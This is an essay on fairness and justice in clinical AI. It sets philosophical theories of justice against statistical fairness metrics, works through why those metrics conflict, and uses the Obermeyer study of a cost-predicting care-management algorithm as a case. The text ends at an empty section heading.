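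Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, attacks this whole approach. In its pure form, she argues, it abandons people who were imprudent, and most luck egalitarians avoid that result only by forcing everyone to buy insurance for their own good. She also objects that it bases people's claims on their inferiority to others, which expresses pity rather than respect, and that it requires officials to make intrusive judgements about who is responsible for their own misfortune. The last objection is particularly relevant to AI, because a model that ranked patients by responsibility would need records of how each of them had lived.

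According to Anderson, the aim of justice should be to end oppression and create a community whose members "stand in relations of equality to others". She holds that citizens owe one another secure access to the conditions of freedom, even when someone needs help because of their own bad choices. The table does not help assess this either. A relational egalitarian would ask whether the worse-off group had a say in choosing the tool, whether its members can challenge what the tool does, and whether doctors treat them with contempt. These concerns underlie WHO's demands about participation and power.

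Luck egalitarians can reply that when compensation is insulting, people should be compensated more tactfully, and that the insult does not make unchosen disadvantages fair. The relational view also has difficulty explaining why society should care for the dying. Course notes in Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160* ask why it should, if health care matters because it enables people to live as equals and the dying never will. The notes suggest that there are humanitarian reasons unrelated to equality. That seems right, so relational equality cannot be the only aim of a health system.

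Madison Powers and Ruth Faden, who work on justice in public health, look for injustice in how institutions give some groups unfair power and advantage, so that poor schooling, insecure work and bad health reinforce one another. *Bounded Justice and the Limits of Health Equity* concludes that health equity cannot be pursued in isolation, because unjust institutions elsewhere keep producing ill health. If so, even tool 2 addresses the effects of injustice, not its causes. But it would still give people in the worse-off group four more healthy years, which is a lot to give up while waiting for the institutions to change.

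### Does the word "bias" impose a theory?

Since all of these theories have serious defenders, it is not obvious that a regulator may impose one of them. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025), in *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, argue that regulators often implicitly impose one when they call an algorithm biased. The accusation implies that somebody must fix the algorithm, restrict its use or compensate people. It is a moral demand when it comes from people who have or seek power over others, including the writers of guidelines. They argue that such a demand is authoritarian unless nobody could reasonably reject it. They count a rejection as reasonable only if both sides reason flawlessly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality. They think a libertarian could not reasonably reject some vaccine mandates by this standard.

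Common definitions of algorithmic bias refer to "inequities", "unfair outcomes" or a disproportionately adverse impact on protected groups. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, these definitions assume that it is wrong to widen a gap between groups. In their main example, human graders who look for diabetic eye disease catch 90% of the cases that need a specialist. A program catches 97% in one ethnic group and 100% in everyone else. Strict egalitarians would forbid the program. Moderate egalitarians might allow it but would still see something wrong with it. Sufficientarians might see nothing wrong, because 97% is surely enough. Libertarians might also see nothing wrong, because they consider a distribution unjust only if it results from force, theft or deception. Because these theories disagree, a regulator should not call the program biased.

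The example comes from a real program in Singapore, which *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World* (Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2024) had already examined. The program detected 97.1% of the serious cases among Malay patients, 99.3% among Indian patients and 100% among Chinese patients, while human graders may catch as few as 90%. It also raised many more false alarms than the graders, so its designers meant humans to check the images it flagged. Malays are at least 20% of Singapore's diabetics but only 7.3% of the patients referred to specialists for this disease.

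Whether the program would widen that gap depends on what causes it. If biased graders were missing Malay patients' disease, the program would narrow the gap by taking over much of the graders' work. If the gap exists because fewer Malay patients attend screening, for example because they have insecure jobs or distrust doctors, the Malay share of referrals would fall slightly, from 7.3% to 7.1%, and the program would resemble tool 1. Out of every 1,000 referrals now, 73 are for Malay patients. Raising detection from 90% to 97% for them and to 100% for everyone else would add about six Malay referrals and 103 others.

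Muyskens and colleagues would use the program anyway, because every group gains and the difference in accuracy is small, but they recommend also working to bring more Malay patients to screening. They consider whether using a less accurate program on a minority is disrespectful, and reply that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure oxygen in the blood, are often less accurate on darker skin too. This comparison is not very reassuring, because the oximeter is a standard example of an unfair device.

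The public justification argument still allows some accusations of bias. Suppose the program caught only 89% of cases in the minority, fewer than the graders catch. Sufficientarians would say that these patients get less than acceptable care. Libertarians could call using the program deception, because patients expect at least the normal standard from a doctor. Utilitarians would point out that the hospital could use the program for everyone else and keep the graders for this group. Muralidharan and colleagues therefore propose defining an algorithm as biased against a group if it is less accurate for that group, using it produces an injustice even by the most permissive reasonable theory, and nobody could reasonably deny that its users are neglecting their responsibilities. They add the last condition because people can worsen an injustice without doing wrong, as when a family moves its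 child out of an underfunded school.

Muralidharan and colleagues argue that libertarians who oppose laws against private discrimination can still think it wrong and favour social pressure against it. This is their reply to the worry that libertarians permit so much that almost nothing would count as bias. On their view, a lender's program that rejects a Black applicant and accepts a white one with the same risk would still count as biased. Muralidharan and colleagues add that anyone who sees nothing wrong with such discrimination has to explain why the harm and disrespect do not matter, which they think would be difficult.

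This argument is a good reason not to treat every gap as proof of bias. By the same argument, the skin-cancer program that improved detection for every group, though most for people with light skin, would also not count as biased, although WHO wants developers to avoid introducing disparities. But the proposed definition seems too narrow. The woman with heart failure who missed a nursing place because she lived far from the hospital would not count as a victim of bias if the model was equally accurate for other patients like her. Another difficulty is that philosophers disagree, apparently reasonably, about whether moral demands need public justification at all. If they do, the least demanding reasonable theory always determines what is required, which Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge many people will find implausible.

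### The right to health

Human rights law may be a less contested basis for the principles, because most governments have accepted it by treaty, whatever theory of justice their citizens hold. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognizes everyone's right to "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health". General Comment 14, a United Nations committee's influential but not legally binding explanation of this right, calls for health care that is available, accessible without discrimination, acceptable to the people who use it and of good quality. States may reach the full standard gradually as their resources allow, but they must avoid discrimination and have a national plan now.

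Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, apply this to AI. What is attainable rises with technology, so states now owe their people vaccines that were once a novelty. If an AI tool clearly improves care or access at a reasonable cost, governments should not restrict it unnecessarily and may have to pay for it. They must weigh its benefits against its risks and other uses of the money, and consider who gains and who loses. A better overall result is not enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups that already bear the heaviest burden. But Prince and colleagues distinguish between making a group worse off and helping it less than others, and they would not reject a tool merely because some inequality exists.

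In the three-tool example, this counts against tool 3, which takes seven healthy years from one group, but does not clearly rule out tool 1, since both groups gain. General Comment 14 warns against favouring expensive treatments for a privileged few over basic care for many more people. If tool 1 reads costly scans, that is a reason to prefer tool 2. The right to health therefore excludes some options but does not settle much of the philosophical disagreement.

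In *Why a Right to Health Makes No Sense, and What Does*, Hahn and Muntaner (2020) argue that a right to the highest attainable standard of health is unclear and unattainable. They would replace it with a right to equitable access to the available resources for health, including the social conditions that affect it. Their proposal is more practical, but it still needs a theory of what "equitable" means.

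### Solidarity and control over data

Another objection to the principles is that fairness covers too little of justice. Braun and Hummel (2022), in *Data justice and data solidarity*, note that the European Commission's expert group adopted most of the principles of bioethics but replaced "justice" with "fairness". They argue that a system could distribute its benefits fairly and follow fair procedures, yet still fail to recognise people or help to oppress them. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose account of justice starts from the problems of domination and oppression. She defines domination as excluding people from decisions about their own actions.

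Braun and Hummel also use Linnet Taylor's account of data justice, which has three parts. People should be visible in data when they need representation and invisible when they need privacy. They should be free to use or withdraw from data technologies, and to share in the benefits. They should also be able to challenge discrimination. Visibility alone may achieve little. In North America, data clearly showed the heavy toll of COVID-19 on Black and Indigenous communities, but those who allocated vaccines often did not consider such disadvantages.

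For this reason Braun and Hummel want to add data solidarity, a commitment to put right the injustices that people experience through data. People would listen to those whom a data system has neglected, treat their concerns as their own and turn that support into enforceable rules. Braun and Hummel admit that solidarity is not inherently just, because people can also show it to the privileged, so it needs a theory of justice to direct it. *Rare disease genomics and justice* (2026) reports a talk by the political scientist Barbara Prainsack, who sees solidarity and theories of justice as complementary, because solidarity can help people notice injustices that a theory had overlooked.

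A defender of fairness could answer that the dispute is partly about what "fairness" means. Tiribelli (2023), in *Beyond Bias and Discrimination*, defines fairness to include an equal right to justification, alongside fair opportunity and the difference principle. That right would entitle patients to know how an algorithm profiles them and to contest the result. Much of the objection does not apply to fairness defined this broadly, but it remains a reasonable complaint about developers who only compare error rates.

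A more practical conflict arises between patients' control over their data and the need for representative data. Hummel and Braun (2020), in *Just data?*, argue that patients should be able to find out what others can infer from their data, choose which projects may use them, and withdraw them entirely. Each of these rights is easy to defend for one patient, but if many members of a minority distrust the hospital and withdraw their records, a model trained on the remaining records will probably work less well for that minority, including members who stayed. WHO asks for both privacy and representative data. To provide both, a hospital would have to earn enough trust that people choose to leave their records in.

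## How is fairness measured, and why can the measures not all be met?

The National Academy of Medicine wants standard metrics for bias but leaves others to choose among the many formulas. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, a model that satisfies one formula usually has to fail some of the others.

Most fairness formulas start from the same few counts. Suppose a model screens two groups of 1,000 people each for a disease. It flags some people as probably ill, and the hospital later finds out who had the disease.

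| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 100 |
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Healthy | 800 | 900 |
| Healthy but flagged | 160 | 80 |

Three ratios describe how well the model did:

- Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the model flags, P(flag | ill). It is 160/200 in group 1 and 80/100 in group 2, so 80% in both.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy people whom the model flags by mistake, P(flag | healthy). It is 160/800 in group 1, or 20%, and 80/900 in group 2, or 8.9%.
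- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are really ill, P(ill | flag). It is 50% in both groups.

### Metrics that compare groups

Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group: P(flag | group 1) = P(flag | group 2). The model above fails because it flags 32% of group 1 and 16% of group 2. This measure reflects the idea of justice as an equal split. It makes sense for a service that everyone needs equally, and perhaps where doctors diagnose one group so rarely that its recorded disease rates are unreliable. Otherwise it fits medicine badly. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A perfect model would fail, since it would flag only the people with the disease, 200 in group 1 and 100 in group 2. A model can also pass by selecting people accurately in one group and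 inaccurately in the other. If it flagged 240 people in each group, at least 140 of those in group 2 would be healthy.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives. One, equal opportunity, requires equal sensitivity, P(flag | ill, group 1) = P(flag | ill, group 2). One of their examples is lending, where people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan whatever their group. In medicine, this comes close to treatment according to need, at least for detection. The example model passes. But equal opportunity sets no requirement for healthy people, so the model would still pass if it flagged every healthy person in group 2. A good model can also fail. If the cancers in one group are mostly small and early, even an excellent radiologist will miss more of them, so the gap in sensitivity does not prove carelessness.

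Equalized odds requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates, so that both kinds of mistake fall equally on both groups. Developers often choose it for diagnostic tests because they want a test to work equally well for everyone (Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko, 2021, *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*). The example model fails this standard, at 20% against 8.9%. But developers can meet it by making a model worse, since a model that flags everybody or nobody meets it perfectly. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, cite evidence that such rules have in practice made models worse for the better-served groups without helping the others. Hardt and colleagues see the rule more favourably. They argue that if a hospital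 cannot benefit from a model that works well only for the majority, it has a reason to collect better data on everyone else.

Predictive parity requires a flag to have the same predictive value in both groups, P(ill | flag, group 1) = P(ill | flag, group 2). A doctor can then take a flag equally seriously in either group, which is one way of treating like cases alike. The example model meets this requirement, but a model could also meet it by flagging only 20 of the 100 ill people in group 2, along with 20 healthy ones. Half the flags in that group would still be correct, while 80 ill people would go without help.

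Calibration within groups applies to risk scores rather than flags. Among people in either group with a score of s, a share s should turn out to be ill: P(ill | score = s, group) = s. If a score of 0.3 meant a 30% risk for men and a 20% risk for women, doctors would have good reason to treat the same score differently by sex. Calibration is therefore a sensible minimum, but a weak one. Suppose 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 2 are ill. A model that gave everyone in group 1 a score of 0.2 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.1 would be calibrated. With a threshold of 0.15, it would flag all of group 1 and none of group 2, using no information about patients except their group. Calibration also doesn't guarantee predictive parity. If most flagged patients score 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in the other, a flag indicates a different risk in each group, even though every score is accurate.

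All of these except demographic parity treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so they may not reveal that the target was badly chosen. They also require data on who belongs to which group, and *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) notes that developers can't apply group metrics directly when that information is incomplete.

### Metrics that compare individuals

A model can treat two groups identically on average and still treat two similar patients very differently. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed a rule against this, now known as individual fairness:

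D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how much patients x and y differ in ways relevant to the decision, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) gives patient x's chance of each possible decision, and D measures how much two patients' chances differ. If two patients are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting a nursing place may differ by at most ten percentage points. A fixed threshold breaks this rule. Patients with risks of 0.299 and 0.301 are nearly identical, but a threshold of 0.30 guarantees one a place and gives the other no chance. To comply, the hospital would need something like a lottery for patients near the threshold.

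*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects individual fairness with Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. Like Aristotle's formula, individual fairness does not say which people are alike, so somebody has to choose d, the measure of distance between them. The two women with equally severe heart failure, one living near the hospital and the other two hours away, show why the choice matters. If d measures severity, they are almost the same patient and should have almost the same chance of getting a nurse. If d measures past emergency admissions, they are far apart and the model may treat them differently. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the choice of d one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want d to be public and open to revision, and suggest that a regulator might set it. They also mention a cardiology project that searched scans, heart sounds and doctors' reports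 for similar patients, but it did not yet provide the distance measure they needed.

Counterfactual fairness compares a patient with a hypothetical version of the same patient. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, require that for a person with characteristics x in group a,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | x, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a)

where Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the same person would have received as a member of group a′. To calculate it, a developer needs a causal model of how group membership affects everything else. The developer uses what is known about the person to estimate the hidden background factors, then changes the group, and then works out what else would change, including the prediction. This is more demanding than a counterfactual audit, which changes only the group stated in the record and leaves the person's job, address and blood pressure as they were.

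Counterfactual fairness rests on an idea of justice close to luck egalitarianism, that nobody should fare worse because of a trait they did not choose. Kusner and colleagues show that the most straightforward way to meet this standard is to use only facts that group membership does not influence. In medicine, this can seriously harm patients. If poor housing and discrimination raise blood pressure in a minority, a model that predicts strokes would generally have to ignore blood pressure, although these patients are at higher risk and need treatment more. Ignoring such effects stops a bank from punishing people for past injustice, but in a stroke clinic it would mean ignoring patients' illness.

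The causal model is also hard to check. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that somebody must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that the effort achieves little, because any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially changed to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva, who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, replies in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that different causal models can explain the same data. For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity but ignores causes, a critic can therefore find a causal model that fits the data and under which the predictor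 is unfair. This is a good answer to the claim of equivalence, but it does little to help a hospital choose a causal model.

### Why the metrics conflict

The unequal false positive rates in the example are not the developer's fault. They follow from an identity in Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which takes only a few lines to derive. Let p be the disease rate in a group of N people. The number of true positives is TP = sensitivity × p × N, and the number of false positives is FP = FPR × (1 − p) × N. By definition PPV = TP/(TP + FP), which rearranges to FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Substituting the first two expressions and dividing by (1 − p) × N gives

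FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If both groups have a sensitivity of 80% and a predictive value of 50%, the last two factors are the same for each. The first factor is 0.25 in group 1 and 0.11 in group 2, so the false positive rates must be 20% and 8.9%.

If the hospital insisted on equal false positive rates, it would have to give up either equal predictive values or equal sensitivity. If it raised the false positive rate in group 2 to 20%, the model would flag 180 healthy people along with the 80 ill ones, and the predictive value would fall to 80/260, or about 31%. Keeping the predictive value at 50% would require a sensitivity of 180%, which is impossible. The hospital could instead lower the false positive rate in group 1 to 8.9% and keep the predictive value at 50%, but sensitivity there would drop to about 36%, and the model would miss 129 ill people instead of 40.

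Under this identity, the measures can all be equal across groups only if the groups have the same disease rate or the model never flags a healthy person. The conflict is smaller when the disease rates are closer. With disease rates of 20% and 19%, the false positive rates would be 20% and 18.8%, a difference few people would object to.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They wanted calibration within groups, the same average score for ill people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both groups. Call the average score of healthy people x and that of ill people y. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of ill people in each group. In the example this means that

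800x + 200y = 200 for group 1, and 900x + 100y = 100 for group 2.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. So all three conditions can hold only if the model is never wrong or the disease rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to doctors' estimates as well as to software.

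Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for either group. Both claims were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive values had to have unequal error rates.

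Kusner and colleagues avoid the conflict by changing what the model predicts. They argue that if group membership causes part of an outcome, developers should aim to predict only the part it did not cause. This works given their assumptions, but it has the same problem as the stroke model, because doctors have to treat the whole disease, including the part that group membership caused.

### Whether a flag brings help or a burden

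In a criminal court, a high-risk rating can mean a longer sentence, so people who are wrongly flagged have the strongest complaint. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores are instead used to offer people support, which makes a flag a benefit. The nursing scheme works this way. A healthy patient who gets a few unnecessary phone calls loses very little, but an ill patient who isn't flagged goes without a nurse. Equal sensitivity therefore matters much more in this scheme than equal false positive rates. If a flag led to a biopsy, the false positive rates of 20% and 8.9% would matter a good deal, because healthy people in group 1 would face more than twice the risk of a needless procedure.

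Fletcher and colleagues compare tests for strep throat and HIV. For strep throat, doctors may prefer to catch every case, because unnecessary antibiotics cause little alarm. For HIV, they suggest, clinics may prefer to avoid false positives because of the stigma, even if this means missing some infections. The HIV example is debatable, since a missed infection goes untreated and can spread, but it shows that the harms of a wrong result are not only medical.

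The same decision often helps one patient and harms another, as when a drug with severe side effects is given to someone who has the disease and to someone who does not. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) builds on earlier work that gives a value to each of the four combinations of decision and outcome and compares the average value between groups. Ordinary metrics such as sensitivity and predictive value are special cases of these averages. An egalitarian can then minimise the gap between groups, a follower of Rawls can raise the lower average, a prioritarian can give the lower average extra weight, and a sufficientarian can check that every group reaches a minimum.

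Wilms and Heitz also prove that, whatever technique the developer uses, the best compromises between fairness and the decision-maker's own goals set thresholds on each person's probability, and these thresholds can differ between groups. Under some metrics, the best rule selects people with lower probabilities over people with higher ones. In a clinic, this could mean passing over the patients most likely to be ill to make two averages equal, which few doctors would consider fair.

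### Net benefit

Instead of equalising error rates, some researchers would calibrate the model in each group, use one threshold for everyone and judge the result by how much good it does. Suppose treating an ill person does four times as much good as treating a healthy person does harm. Among five people who each have a 20% risk, we would expect one to gain four units and four to lose one unit each, so treatment breaks even at that risk and is worthwhile above it. If the benefit and harm are the same in both groups, the right threshold is also the same. Raising it for one group would deny treatment to people who would benefit on average, and lowering it would lead to treating people who would be harmed on average.

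Net benefit expresses this in one number. For a threshold t,

NB = (TP − t/(1 − t) × FP)/N

With t = 20%, each false positive offsets a quarter of a true positive. The example model has a net benefit of (160 − 40)/1,000 = 0.12 in group 1 and (80 − 20)/1,000 = 0.06 in group 2. Raising the false positive rate in group 2 to 20% would cut its net benefit by almost half, to (80 − 45)/1,000 = 0.035, without any gain for group 1.

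The 0.12 and 0.06 might suggest that the model favours group 1. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues explain why plain net benefit misleads here. If a hospital treats nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, although the group with more disease is clearly worse off. They therefore put the disease rate back into the formula:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × NB

where λ is the share of the harm from the disease that treatment prevents. A group scores 1 if nobody in it suffers from the disease and 0 if everybody is ill and untreated. With λ = 0.5, the example model raises group 1 from 0.80 to 0.86 and group 2 from 0.90 to 0.93. Group 1 gains more but is still worse off, and the gap narrows from 0.10 to 0.07. With equal false positive rates the gap would narrow further, to under 0.06, but only because group 2 would be worse off than with the original model.

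Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried this on two models built from UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. One predicted type 2 diabetes in 477,558 people, so that doctors could offer a diet and exercise programme to anyone with a five-year risk above 15%. Without any programme, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 in the white group and 9,380 in the Asian group. With the model, the scores rose to 9,808 and 9,435, and the gap shrank by 48. Picking 5% of people at random would also count as progress if only the gap were measured, because it shrank the gap by 25, but it did so by harming both groups with unnecessary treatment.

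The other model selected people for lung cancer scans. When the researchers limited it to 3% of the population, they had to choose between the total benefit and the benefit to the most deprived fifth. Across the best available thresholds, the total varied by only 0.8 per 10,000 people, while the score of the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. A prioritarian would readily favour the most deprived fifth, and even a utilitarian would lose little total benefit by agreeing.

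Pfohl and colleagues also used net benefit to compare ways of making health models fairer. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that they found adding fairness terms to a model's training typically did not increase net benefit, and that they recommended training the model normally and adjusting thresholds afterwards. In *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) propose training models directly on a smoothed version of net benefit.

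Net benefit seems the most useful of these measures for medicine, because it measures what happens to patients. But someone has to choose values for t and λ, and patients can reasonably disagree about how bad an unnecessary biopsy is. Using a single threshold also assumes that treatment works equally well for everyone. If it works less well in one group, the best threshold for that group is higher, so its members will get less treatment for a reason that may itself be unjust.

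### Ranking patients by time

Many medical models predict when something will happen rather than whether it will. The usual measure for these survival models is the concordance index. For a model that predicts strokes, the index is the probability that the model gave the higher risk to whichever of two patients had a stroke first. An index of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, split this index by group. Their group-conditional concordance index is

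xCI(a, b) = P(R₁ > R₂ | T₁ < T₂, patient 1 in group a, patient 2 in group b)

where R is the predicted risk and T the time until the event. The ordinary index is a weighted average of these values, so it can look good while one of them is poor. In a standard model of ten-year stroke risk, the index was 0.72 among Black patients and 0.75 among white patients, which seems fair enough. But when a Black patient had a stroke before a white patient, the model ranked them correctly 83% of the time, and when the white patient had it first, only 62%. For PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equations for cardiovascular risk, the order of the sexes switched. The equations ranked women against women better than men against men (0.83 against 0.75), but they ranked a man correctly before a woman more often than the reverse (0.82 against 0.76).

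Wang and colleagues connect the index with Rawls. They take fair equality of opportunity to mean that people with similar clinical need should have a similar chance of being prioritised correctly, whatever their group, and the difference principle to mean that the most severe cases should come first. The first connection is reasonable, and is much the same idea as Hardt's equal opportunity. The second is unconvincing, because a ranking can be equally accurate for everyone while the worst-off group remains badly off. The smallest of the index values, which they also propose as a measure, looks more Rawlsian, but the aim in maximising it is to make the worst comparison more accurate rather than to improve anyone's health.

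Unequal disease rates are a problem for the index too. Wang and colleagues show that raising one group's predicted risks improves the ranking of pairs in which that group's member falls ill first, but worsens it for pairs in which the other group's member does. The calibrated model that scored everyone in group 1 at 0.2 and everyone in group 2 at 0.1 would rank every pair correctly when the person from group 1 fell ill first, and every pair wrongly otherwise. In the stroke example, Black Americans have more strokes on average than white Americans, so part of the gap probably reflects a real difference in risk. Closing the gap could mean scoring Black patients below their true risk, which would move them down a queue for preventive care.

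Wang and colleagues recommend the index mainly for queues and waiting lists, where moving one patient up moves others down. They accept that calibration, error rates and clinical benefit may matter more when a service is available to everyone who needs it. They also argue that calibration is a poor guide to allocating scarce care because a perfectly calibrated model could rank everyone wrongly. That claim is too strong, because if a model is calibrated at every score, people with higher scores do fall ill more often, though the scores may be too coarse to separate one patient from another.

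### What researchers actually measure

In *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) searched five databases up to September 2024 and analysed 467 papers. Cancer, radiology and cardiology were among the better-studied fields, while anaesthesiology, family medicine, rheumatology and several others had fewer than five papers each. An earlier review had counted about 200 studies of AI in oral health by 2020, but Liu and colleagues found only one on the fairness of AI in that field.

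Race or ethnicity appeared in 56% of the papers, gender or sex in 52% and age in 30%. Income, language and location appeared less often. Two-thirds of the papers used only public data sets, which record only some characteristics. All the studies were retrospective.

Group metrics appeared in 435 papers (93%) and individual fairness in 20 (4%). Of the 435, 346 compared performance, such as sensitivity or accuracy, and 134 compared the share of people flagged. Only 14 considered calibration. This balance is odd for medicine, where disease rates often differ between groups and doctors act on predicted risks. Another 18 papers dealt with fair distribution, mostly of data and computing among hospitals rather than of care among patients. Of the 267 papers that tried to reduce bias, 176 changed how the model was built or trained, while 31 adjusted its output afterwards, as Pfohl and colleagues recommend.

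## What should a model predict, and from whose data?

Most fairness formulas treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so a model can satisfy them and still send help to the wrong people. This happened in US hospital programmes very similar to the nursing scheme, because the developers of a widely used algorithm had chosen the wrong target for it to predict.

### Cost in place of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial product that hospitals and insurers used to pick patients for "high-risk care management", which provides extra nursing attention and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had records from one large teaching hospital for 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured. They also had the algorithm's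 inputs, scores and target, which outsiders can rarely get.

The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was at or above the 97th percentile. It asked the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them. The score came from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

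At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, among patients with the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The gap in blood sugar control alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

To see how this affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated a different ranking. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients whom the hospital would identify automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. These are percentages of the selected group, although the paper's abstract calls them the "percentage of Black patients receiving additional help", and the host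 of the Commonwealth Fund podcast episode *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias* uses nearly the same words. By a rough calculation from the study's numbers, the percentage of Black patients whom the hospital selected would have risen from between 4% and 5% to about 12%.

The algorithm was fair as a predictor of cost. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs the next year ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score), so it was well calibrated. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest reasons including transport, inflexible jobs, how doctors treat Black patients, and a distrust of medicine that some studies trace to the Tuskegee syphilis study.

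Black patients at this hospital cost 12% more on average ($8,442 against $7,540), although some summaries, including *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, say simply that they cost less. They also had 58% more active illnesses (1.90 against 1.20). An auditor who compared only average spending would have concluded that Black patients were getting slightly more than their share.

Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Suppose a patient needs care worth N and gets a fraction a of it. The recorded cost is aN, so a model that predicts cost perfectly ranks patients by aN. If a is 1 in one group and 0.8 in another, people in the second group must need 1.25 times as much care to get the same score. Kusner and Loftus likewise point out that treatment people can't get is, by definition, cheaper. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint their comment beside the study in a course reader,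 *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

### What a different target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in their target. The table covers the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest. It shows how much of each outcome these patients accounted for and how many of them were Black.

| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the top 3% |
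|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share, to 26.7%. It also reduced the programme's potential savings very little, since the illness model identified almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model. The 26.7% is well below the simulated 46.5%, but the two are not directly comparable because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, whereas a model has to predict them.

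Doctors in the study could also make a later correction by using their own judgement about whom to enrol. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been picked at random. The doctors' judgement, along with various administrative rules, therefore added about one percentage point. Enrolling the same number of patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

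Other corrections look no more promising. Removing race from the inputs could not have helped, because the algorithm never used race. Checking calibration against cost would have found no problem. *Toward equitable digital health* lists the case under "feature selection", the choice of inputs, but a developer who removed past costs from the inputs and still predicted future costs would have much the same problem. A hospital could have lowered the threshold for Black patients, but to know how far, it would have needed a good measure of illness, and with that measure it could have predicted illness instead.

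A count of diagnosed illnesses may be lowest for the people with the worst access to care, because patients need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. The count also does not measure how much a nurse could help, which the researchers acknowledge is much harder to estimate.

Predicting cost also has some justification, since the programme was partly meant to save money. In *Untangling AI Bias with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer*, a podcast interview (Williams, 2024), Obermeyer replies that even an insurer seeking only profit should not predict cost, because the algorithm finds people who already get plenty of care and misses people who cost little now but will cost a great deal once their untreated diabetes leads to an amputation. This is a good argument against predicting next year's total costs, but a weaker one against predicting avoidable costs or costs over ten years.

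Sometimes a model still has to predict cost because the decision is about money. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, adjusts its payments to health plans based on their members' expected costs. If a group has received too little care, past spending on its members is a poor guide to what a plan should spend on them. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes a study that set "fair spending targets" for racial and ethnic groups and built two algorithms to meet them. The study found that payments could become fairer without a loss of overall predictive performance. But somebody has to decide what fair spending would have been, because it can't be determined from past records.

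### What happened after the study

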